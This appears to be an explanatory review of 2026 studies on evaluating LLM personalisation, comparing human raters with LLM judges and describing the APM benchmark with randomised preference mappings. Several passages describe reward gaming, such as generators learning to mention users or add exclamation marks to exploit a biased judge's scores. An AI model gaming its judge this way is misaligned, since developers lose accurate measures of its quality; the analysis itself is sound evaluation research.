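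## Models that mention the user, and judges that reward it: a study with human raters

A judge that gives extra credit for mentioning facts about the user will favour systems that mention them often, even if users don't benefit. Lechen Zhang, Jiarui Liu and Tal August found signs of this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, published in June 2026. They compared human raters with five models at each step from reading a user's conversations to judging a personalised answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

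### Three stages, from conversations to answers

The study uses 550 conversations from about 50 users of WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The same three paid raters, who were not among these users, judged the output of every stage.

| Stage | What the models did | What the raters judged | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Listed facts about a user from past conversations | 1,983 facts | 5,949 |
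| Relevance | Decided which facts should affect the answer to a new question | 3,973 pairs of a fact and a question | 11,919 |
| Writing | Answered the question using the relevant facts | 80 pairs of answers, with 367 comparisons | 1,101 |

In the first stage, Llama extracted all the facts, and the raters marked each one as plausible, uncertain or wrong. They also checked facts about 30 users from three synthetic datasets. Facts were harder to extract from real conversations, where the raters found problems with an additional 22% of them. GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful facts by cause and attributed more than half to overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French. Some profiles may also mix up several people, because WildChat identifies users only by IP address.

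Llama was the worst of the five models at spotting its own mistakes. With a simple prompt, it caught 23% of the problematic facts, while the other four caught 47% to 58%. This looks like self-preference, but Llama was also the most lenient model in the later stages, so it may just judge all responses leniently.

For the second stage, Zhang, Liu and August paired the facts about real users with 41 questions from a different dataset. In the third stage, each model wrote answers using the facts that most raters had called relevant. The WildChat users had not asked any of these questions, so the study has no judgements from the users themselves to compare with the raters' judgements.

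### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

The raters and the models each decided whether a fact should influence the answer. Zhang, Liu and August measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, two judges who each mark 20% of the facts as relevant would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 82%, κ is about 0.44.

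| Who is compared | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.597 |
| Two human raters | 0.426 |
| A model and a human rater | 0.300 |

The models agree with each other more than the human raters do, but they share a much looser standard, so their agreement doesn't show that they are more reliable than people at this task. Each rater marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Even for Claude, the most precise of the five models, the majority of raters agreed with only 37% of the facts it marked.

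The models' looser standard for relevance explains much of their low agreement with people. Suppose a rater marks 20% of the facts as relevant, and a model marks those same facts plus another 30%. They agree on 70% of the facts and would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is only 0.40, even though the model missed none of the rater's facts. The real models were fairly close to this pattern, finding 82% to 98% of the facts that most raters considered relevant. Their main error was marking too many others.

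Combining the five models' votes would not fix this, since they all apply the looser standard. Their agreement on this task is good evidence of how models interpret the question, but not of which facts people would want an answer to use.

The models' answers were partly defensible, because the instructions said to answer "yes" if a fact would change the response in any way, including its tone or choice of examples. Taken literally, that covers many facts. A smaller Qwen model marked the user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, because a creative person might appreciate more examples. The raters seem to have applied a stricter standard than the instructions required.

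*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern outside personalisation, with judges agreeing more with each other than with human labels. It lists literal reading, shared training and unwritten conventions as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them.

The human figures have weaknesses too. Zhang, Liu and August picked three raters who had agreed reasonably well in a pilot, so other people might agree less. According to a caption, the raters' screen also showed the models' votes for reference. If the raters saw those votes throughout, their judgements probably moved towards the models', and the real gap between people and models could be larger than the study found.

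Stronger judges can make more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on general questions with known preferred answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula in the previous section, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.20, though they were right just 66% of the time.

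Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew random samples of 100 answer pairs from one category and had ten judges vote on each pair. They found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

Training on human labels can correct the shared standard. After Zhang, Liu and August trained the small Qwen model on the raters' majority decisions, people considered 61% of its selected facts relevant, up from 27%. But the model also selected fewer facts, and found 67% of the relevant ones, down from 94%.

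### What the raters thought of the answers

In the third stage, the raters and the LLM judges compared a personalised answer with a generic one, without knowing which was which. For each relevant fact about the user, they gave a rating from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

The raters had chosen the facts themselves, which should have given personalisation a good chance. Even so, they judged 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones, including ties. That figure seems to count individual ratings rather than answers, since it matches 601 of the 1,101 ratings. The average rating slightly favoured personalisation. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude did a little better than neutral, while those from Qwen and Gemma did worse.

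Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found in *Tailored to you* that people who got relationship advice for five days noticed that it was personalised but did not rate it as more useful or appropriate.

All five LLM judges were more enthusiastic than the human raters.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
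| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama, an open-weight model, has the highest correlation with human ratings in the study's results, at 0.376, although the study's text says that proprietary judges match human ratings better than open-weight ones. The top three judges are too close to rank. If all 367 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for Llama's correlation would run from about 0.28 to 0.46. The true interval is wider because most answers supplied several comparisons.

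Llama also inflated its ratings the most. A judge can inflate its ratings and still correlate well with human raters. If it adds one point to every personalised answer, their order stays the same, but it will rate personalised answers clearly above generic ones that people consider equally good. A good correlation is therefore not enough to validate a judge that compares personalised answers with generic ones.

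### From a writing habit to a grading habit

Suppose a user with young children asks for weekend trip ideas. One answer begins "As a parent, you'll love these" and gives the same list of museums and walks that anyone would get. Another never mentions the children, but suggests short walks that end at a playground. The second answer makes better use of the information about the user, even though the first is more visibly personalised.

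Zhang, Liu and August suspected that LLM judges give too much credit to answers that mention the user. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, also treats using personal facts too often or too explicitly as a central problem.

Zhang, Liu and August had GPT-5.4 identify the answers that explicitly mentioned a relevant fact about the user, then compared each judge's average rating for answers with and without such mentions. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same rating, with a difference of 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to answers with mentions. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, close to the human result, while Claude rated them 0.39 points lower and was the only judge with a significant penalty.

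Claude also mentioned user facts in only 5% of its own answers, the lowest rate of the five models. Models that mentioned these facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions more when judging (rank correlation 0.90, p = 0.04).

A judge can have this kind of bias without recognising its own text. In the example above, a model that often writes "As a parent" may treat that phrase as a sign of a well-personalised answer. It would give the same credit to another developer's model that uses the phrase. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not help, and neither would excluding the judge's own answers if other systems in the comparison also use the phrase often.

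The effect could easily decide a close comparison. Suppose system A mentions user facts in 60% of its answers and system B in 10%, and the answers are otherwise equally good. A judge that adds 0.39 points for a mention would put A ahead by about 0.2 points, and a judge with Claude's penalty would put B ahead by the same amount. For comparison, the human raters preferred personalised answers by only 0.18 points on average. A generator trained on the first judge's scores would probably learn to mention the user more, much as the chatbot trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye.

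### Other explanations for the correlation

Five models are very few for a correlation. Of the 120 ways to order five models, five have a correlation of at least 0.90 with any fixed order, so chance would produce a result this high about 4% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts equally strong negative correlations, gives about 8%.

Ordinary self-preference could also produce the pattern, because the same five models wrote the answers and judged them. If Llama writes many of the answers with mentions and prefers its own answers for some unrelated reason, it will seem to reward mentions. If Claude prefers its own answers, which rarely contain mentions, it will seem to penalise mentions. Zhang, Liu and August do not report the results separately for answers by other models. A better test would add or remove a mention and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

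Even so, such a habit would fit what is known about other judges. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and then pick a winner. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities, so they mostly detected the same differences but weighted them differently. Each judge's weights were very consistent across different sets of answers. All five models may likewise detect that an answer mentions the user but disagree about whether that makes it better.

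If so, researchers may be able to correct the weight without replacing the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual qualities and used labelled examples to recalculate how much each quality should count. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For personalised answers, the labels would have to come from people whose taste matters, ideally the users.

A model can also recognise that a preference doesn't apply and still use it in an answer. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models whether a stored preference applied to a request. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the inapplicable preferences on one benchmark and 74% on two others. But when Gemma wrote answers for the first benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected the inapplicable preferences. Just telling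 a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards made it more likely to decide that a preference applied.

A model that overuses personal facts when writing may therefore be a good judge of whether a fact is relevant. It could still give an answer too much credit for mentioning a relevant fact, which is what the human study measured. Jang and colleagues did not test how models rate finished answers.

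### Asking judges about misuse directly

LLM judges may do better when asked something more specific than which answer they prefer. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave GPT-4.1 detailed guidelines for scoring five kinds of error, including repeating a user's preferences for no reason. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators who followed the same guidelines, with a weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.87.

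However, GPT-4.1 was told in advance whether the answer should use the preference, and working that out is often the hardest part. When Feng and colleagues asked four models to do so from a request and a single preference, the models recognised only 6% to 38% of the preferences they should have ignored, compared with 86% for people. The high agreement therefore shows that a judge can apply a clear rule when it knows which case it is facing, but is little evidence that it can identify the case itself.

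Judges do not always favour more personalisation, either. Liu and colleagues asked judges whether an answer had used a user's history properly, in scenarios where the correct use was known. One judge, Kimi K2.5, flagged 70% of the answers that overused the history, compared with an average of 56% for two human annotators. But it also flagged 26% of the good answers, compared with only 5.5% for the annotators.

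The judges also often mistook one kind of error for its opposite. They classified 26.6% of the answers that ignored a relevant preference as having used an inapplicable one. A developer who relied on these verdicts might make an already overcautious system even more cautious about using preferences.

When judges saw a good answer next to a flawed one, they picked the good one 89% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, they gave the good one a higher score in only 63% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. Liu and colleagues had matched these answers for style and level of detail. In the human study, judges also compared answers side by side, but those answers weren't matched, so an opening like "As a parent" could still sway the result.

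### How much does rater noise limit the judges?

The best LLM judge's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.376, but the raters' average correlation with each other was also low, at 0.325. No judge could match their average rating perfectly, because part of it reflects mood, inattention and other chance factors.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters. If r is the average correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of n raters is

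R = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated scoring for language learners, uses two benchmarks based on this reliability. A perfect judge would have a correlation of √R with the raters' average, and one more human rater would be expected to have a correlation of √(r · R) with it. The table applies these formulas to r = 0.325.

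| Number of raters averaged | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation for one more rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

With three raters, the ceiling is 0.77, and Llama's 0.376 is about half of that. Noise therefore explains part of the low score, but a better judge could still score much higher. Llama is closer to the 0.44 expected of one more human rater. These estimates are rough because they assume that the raters are equally reliable and because the measured correlations are uncertain.

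A judge can predict the average of several raters well even when the raters agree little with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between 16 experts was just 0.158, but an LLM judge's correlation with their average was 0.715. Averaging 16 people removes far more noise than averaging three, so the formula gives a higher ceiling for the judge's correlation, about 0.87.

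Zhang, Liu and August also trained three small reward models on the human ratings. These reached a correlation of about 0.3, no better than the stronger LLM judges, and the researchers conclude that the quality of personalisation is hard to model directly. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence because the reward models had at most 367 rated comparisons to learn from, all with noisy labels, and some of those had to be kept for testing.

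The formulas also treat every disagreement between raters as error, which is questionable when raters are judging by personal taste. One rater may like an answer that begins "As a parent", while another finds it intrusive. Their average would be close to neutral, even though neither is indifferent. The human raters' difference of 0.03 points could hide such opposing preferences, and Claude's lower scores for answers that mention the user could suit only some users.

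More raters would raise the ceiling in the table, but they would only give a better estimate of what outsiders think on average. A judge that predicted one user's taste perfectly could still correlate poorly with that average. To measure how well a judge predicts the user, researchers would need users to rate answers to their own questions, and to rate some answers twice, because the consistency of each user's ratings would set the ceiling.

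## A benchmark built to cancel the judge's bias: Arbitrary Preference Mappings

An LLM judge can rate an answer as highly personalised even when the model that wrote it knew nothing about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) showed this in *APM* with 100 ordinary prompts. Qwen3.5-27B answered each prompt three times, once with no special instructions, once told to write as if it knew the user well, and once told to be warm. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answered each prompt once. Neither model received any information about a user. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then rated the answers from 1 to 10.

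| Answers | Overall quality | Personalisation, judge has no profile | Personalisation, judge has a random profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to write as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |

Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no profile and so could not check whether the familiarity was real. When the judge had a profile, pretending added only 0.6 points, slightly less than warmth did. An effect that small is uncertain with 100 prompts and no published margins of error.

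Model size made a bigger difference in that column. The larger model scored 1.5 points higher than the smaller one, although neither had adapted to any user. Spohn and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores do not separate personalisation from general quality. The higher score may be fair, since a clear answer suits almost any user better than a muddled one. But a researcher who read the scores as a measure of personalisation would wrongly conclude that the larger model was better at personalising.

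Spohn and colleagues also gave the judge realistic personas and report that pretending raised the average score from 0.81 to 1.78, but an average of 0.81 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The judge may have used a different scale, or failed ratings may have counted as zero. The figures are not usable without an explanation.

### Users with random preferences

Spohn and colleagues designed the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark (APM) so that a system gains nothing, on average, from writing answers the judge likes in general. It uses *attributes* such as enthusiastic, anxious or verbose to describe how each simulated user writes, and *response principles* such as persuasive, elaborate or casual to describe answers. There are ten of each.

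A random table of numbers, the matrix C, determines which user attributes go with which preferences. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers. In the next, they might want answers that avoid persuasion, or care only about how casual an answer is. The systems under test have no access to C and can't infer it from general knowledge about what enthusiastic people tend to like.

A user's attributes form a list of numbers, a. An entry is 1 if the user has the attribute, −1 if the user has its opposite and 0 if it plays no role. Multiplying this list by C gives the user's preferences:

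p = C a

The number pⱼ is positive if the user wants answers that follow principle j and negative if the user wants answers that avoid it. The judge rates how strongly an answer y follows each principle, and the reward is the weighted sum of these ratings:

r = p₁J₁(y) + p₂J₂(y) + … + p₁₀J₁₀(y)

Here Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating for principle j, from 1 to 10. In the default version, each user has one active attribute, and C links each attribute to exactly one principle with a random sign. The reward is then one of the judge's ratings, with a plus or minus sign in front.

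The judge sees nothing about the user, so it can't credit an answer for suiting a profile. This also makes it harder for an answer to earn points by mentioning facts about the user, which some of the judges in the previous section seemed to reward.

gpt-oss-120b creates each user's history by rewriting ordinary prompts in that user's style. A system can learn from 4,000 training users and may request a simulated user's score for any answer it tries. It then writes answers for 1,000 new users, given two earlier prompts from each. Spohn and colleagues repeat the whole procedure with ten versions of C.

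### Why an answer that ignores the user averages zero

Suppose a system writes an elaborate answer without looking at the user's history, and the judge gives it 8 for elaborateness. If the user's preference concerns elaborateness, half of the possible mappings reward it, for a score of +8, and half penalise it, for a score of −8, so the average is zero. A judge that overrates elaborate writing might give the answer 10 instead, but +10 and −10 also average zero.

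Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to any number of attributes and principles. It assumes that every entry of C averages zero across mappings, and that C is independent of the user's attributes, the question and the answer. The proof takes three steps.

1. Write the reward as a sum over every pair of a principle j and an attribute i. Each term is Cⱼᵢ · aᵢ · Jⱼ(y).
2. Since C is independent of everything else in the term, the average of the product is the average of Cⱼᵢ times the average of aᵢ · Jⱼ(y).
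3. The average of Cⱼᵢ is zero, so every term averages zero, and so does their sum.

The proof does not require the judge's ratings to be correct. Even if they were badly biased towards formal or gentle answers, the average would still be zero.

A second theorem shows that when two answers are both written without the user's history, the expected win rate of one against the other is exactly 50%, provided that a tie counts as half a win and each set of preferences is as likely as its reverse. For example, if the answers get 8 and 6 for elaborateness, the first wins under the mappings that reward elaborateness and loses under those that penalise it.

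Spohn and colleagues applied the same idea to the answers in the first table. For each prompt and principle, they either kept the judge's rating or replaced it with 11 minus the rating, with equal probability. The four sets of answers then averaged between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5. This checks the arithmetic but doesn't show that the method can detect personalisation. The random flips were unrelated to any user, so even perfectly personalised answers would have averaged about 5.5.

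When answers do adapt to the user, only some of the judge's errors cancel. Suppose a system correctly infers what each user wants, and writes an elaborate answer (rated 8) for users who like elaborateness and a brief one (rated 3) for users who dislike it. Its average reward is (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. If the judge rates everything one point higher, the average is still (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. But if the judge exaggerates the difference, with ratings of 10 and 1, the average rises to 4.5. So although the benchmark fixes the zero point, the size of a measured gain still depends on the judge.

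### Routing works, retrieval barely does

Spohn and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation.

- **Routing** uses a small classifier that reads the user's earlier prompts and predicts which principle matters most to the user, and in which direction. The generator then receives an instruction such as "be persuasive".
- **Retrieval** finds three training users with similar histories and adds information about their preferences to the generator's prompt. One version adds their highest- and lowest-scoring answers, the other a written summary of what they like.
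- **Prompt optimisation** turns the user's history into a vector that is placed in front of the question, and trains the generator to respond to it.

They also tested a routing "oracle", which skips the classifier and receives the user's true preference. The table shows the ratio of wins to losses against the unpersonalised generator, leaving out ties, and the average gain in reward.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B: wins/losses | Gain | Llama 3.1 8B: wins/losses | Gain |
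|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.04 | +0.02 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Retrieval with example answers | 1.17 | +0.22 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 1.16 | +0.26 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Prompt optimisation | – | – | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Routing | 1.79 | +1.11 | 1.40 | +0.65 |
| Routing oracle | 2.88 | +1.93 | 1.64 | +1.00 |

The unpersonalised generator has a ratio close to 1 and a gain close to 0, as the theorems predict. With Qwen, routing wins 64% of non-tied comparisons, retrieval about 54% and the oracle 74%. Prompt optimisation didn't help with Llama, the only model Spohn and colleagues tried it on.

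The oracle loses about a quarter of the decided comparisons even though it knows exactly what the user wants. Spohn and colleagues point out that a short factual question leaves little room for style, and that an unpersonalised answer sometimes happens to match the user's taste. Random variation in the judge's ratings probably causes some of the losses too. The oracle's result is therefore a rough guide to what style instructions can achieve in this benchmark rather than a strict upper limit. When Spohn and colleagues reduced the benchmark to four attributes and four principles, routing had a better ratio than the oracle (3.78 against 3.23).

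Much of the gap between routing and the oracle seems to come from how little information the classifier has about each user. Routing's ratio was 1.52 with one earlier prompt, 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. Training the classifier on the full set of scores, instead of only the strongest preference, helped less, raising the ratio from 1.79 to 1.90.

Personalisation also reduced accuracy on other benchmarks. Spohn and colleagues ran the systems on MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions), TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions) and the part of BBQ that tests for stereotypes about age. With routing, Qwen's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, from 81.0% to 70.5% on TruthfulQA and from 92.9% to 78.8% on BBQ. They call the losses generally small, which is fair for most of the other results, but Qwen made three times as many errors on BBQ. Some of the styles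 may have contributed to this. The right answer to many BBQ questions is that the text doesn't contain enough information, and an instruction to avoid acknowledging uncertainty would make that answer less likely.

The losses were not universal. On TruthfulQA, Llama improved with both retrieval methods and with prompt optimisation, which added 12.7 points.

### Does it help to judge one trait at a time?

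In APM, the judge assesses one principle at a time, and Spohn and colleagues argue that such narrow judgements are less biased than an overall verdict on personalisation. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers some support, citing measurements of how well a judge's ratings on individual criteria explain its overall verdicts. The ratings explained 74% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An overall verdict can therefore depend heavily on factors outside the criteria.

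Asking a judge about several traits at once can also make its scores for them less independent. Teachers who like an essay tend to mark it up on everything, including spelling, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in LLM judges that graded Brazilian exam essays on five skills, using the correlation between a judge's marks for different skills after allowing for the quality of the essay. Marking each skill in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and lowered it for five of six judges. This was an exploratory test on one kind of essay, and Sunkavalli found no good evidence that LLM judges have a stronger halo effect than trained human graders.

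A weaker halo effect doesn't necessarily bring a judge closer to people's ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had three LLM judges apply the same criteria either one at a time or all together, on nine sets of human-labelled texts. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only four of the 27 comparisons. Judging one criterion at a time was more accurate in two of these and less accurate in the other two, both on essays by language learners.

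APM would need separate ratings even if they were no more accurate than an overall verdict. The proof works because a mapping can turn a liking for elaborate answers into a dislike. An overall verdict on how well an answer suits the user can't sensibly be reversed in this way, because nobody wants an answer that suits them badly. A judge's bias in that verdict always counts in the same direction, so it never cancels.

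### Another way to find the zero point

Researchers can't randomise real users' preferences, so they often give the system another person's history instead and measure how much worse it does. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on an older LaMP task, in which a model sorts news articles into 15 categories using articles from the user's profile. The correct categories are known, so the results don't depend on a judge.

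With the user's own history, accuracy was 79.4%. The apparent benefit of that history depended almost entirely on the comparison.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Apparent benefit of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| A random user's history | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| No history, in a model trained to use one | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A model trained without any history | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
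| An artificial history with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |

Comparing a user's own history with a random user's makes the system look very good at personalisation, mainly because the random history covers the wrong topics. Replacing the articles in both histories with just their category labels reproduced 86% of the 10.1-point gap. The random history also did much worse than no history, so most of the gap exists because misleading information hurts performance, rather than because the right information helps.

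For users not seen in training, using their own history scored only 0.65 points higher than using a similar user's history (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). The system may therefore have learned nothing about these users beyond the topics they share with others.

APM avoids the problem with topics, because a user's preferences come from a random table and have no connection to what the user asks about. But it can't show whether a system can distinguish an individual's preferences from those of their type. With one active attribute, there are only 20 types of user (ten attributes and their opposites), and everyone of the same type has identical preferences, so a system that identifies the type needs no further information about the user.

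Romanova and colleagues' comparison with a model trained without history would also be useful in APM when the generator itself is trained, because it would show how much the history adds. Theorem 1 applies only if the answer is independent of the mapping, which is true of an untrained generator. A trained generator may have learned part of the mapping, and each new question is also written in the user's style. It could, for example, learn to give casual answers to anxious-sounding questions and score above zero without any history. This can't explain routing's gain, because the classifier uses only the history.

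### Would a higher score please anyone?

Theorem 1 describes systems that ignore the user. It does not guarantee that a system with a gain of +1.11 would please a real person more than one with a gain of +0.26.

One reason is that the preferences are random by design. This is a sensible defence against stereotypes, but some links between how people write and what they like may be real. If people who write short prompts tend to prefer short answers, a system that matches the length of its answers to the prompt would please many of them. In APM it would gain nothing on average, because users who write long prompts are just as likely to want short answers as long ones. The benchmark rewards systems that learn an arbitrary rule from the scores of thousands of training users, which may not be the skill that matters most with real people.

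Some of the random preferences are also hard to imagine anyone holding. A simulated user can want answers that avoid gentleness or never acknowledge uncertainty, so a system earns a higher reward for being harsh or overconfident with that user.

The users' histories are unrealistic too. Spohn and colleagues counted pairs of words to check that the rewritten prompts differ in style. "Nervous about" is more than 6,000 times as common in the prompts of anxious users as in those of users with other attributes. "Tech savvy" is 190 times as common in the prompts of tech-savvy users, although real tech-savvy people rarely describe themselves that way. Other attributes are harder to tell apart, since "provide concise" is typical of both transactional and highly constrained users. The classifier learns how gpt-oss-120b portrays anxious people, so it might not recognise real ones.

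Research on simulated users suggests that this gap is hard to close with better prompts. *AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated and real users of a conversational search engine. Simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, and real users 12.8. Instructions to be brief and examples of real messages changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users give poor estimates of how well a system does with real users. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic, and say that collecting real users' judgements on this scale would be too expensive.

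The model that writes the histories, gpt-oss-120b, also rates the answers and plays the simulated users during training. Using it to write the histories probably doesn't bias the ratings much, since the judge isn't shown them. Using the same judge in training and the final test is riskier because it makes the evaluation circular, and random signs don't fix that. If the judge wrongly rates answers with exclamation marks as more persuasive, a system can add them for users who want persuasive answers and leave them out for users who don't, and it will score well with both.

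Routing can do little to exploit this, because it only chooses an instruction and the generator isn't trained on the judge's ratings. A method that trained the generator on those ratings could raise its score with little real improvement, as some reward-guided methods did in the Pref-LaMP experiments.

Spohn and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly for its speed and consistency. They asked each candidate judge how strongly an answer followed a principle and, separately, how strongly it avoided that principle. A consistent judge that answers 8 to the first question should answer about 3 to the second. This check is useful, but a judge that consistently mistakes exclamation marks for persuasion would still pass it.

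A small study with people could test the judge's ratings directly. Readers would see two answers to the same question, for example one written with the instruction to be persuasive and one with the instruction not to be, and say which is more persuasive. The study would be much easier to run than one of personal preferences, because readers wouldn't need to know anything about a user. If readers and the judge agreed on most principles, a gain in APM would at least mean that the system had changed its style in a way people notice.
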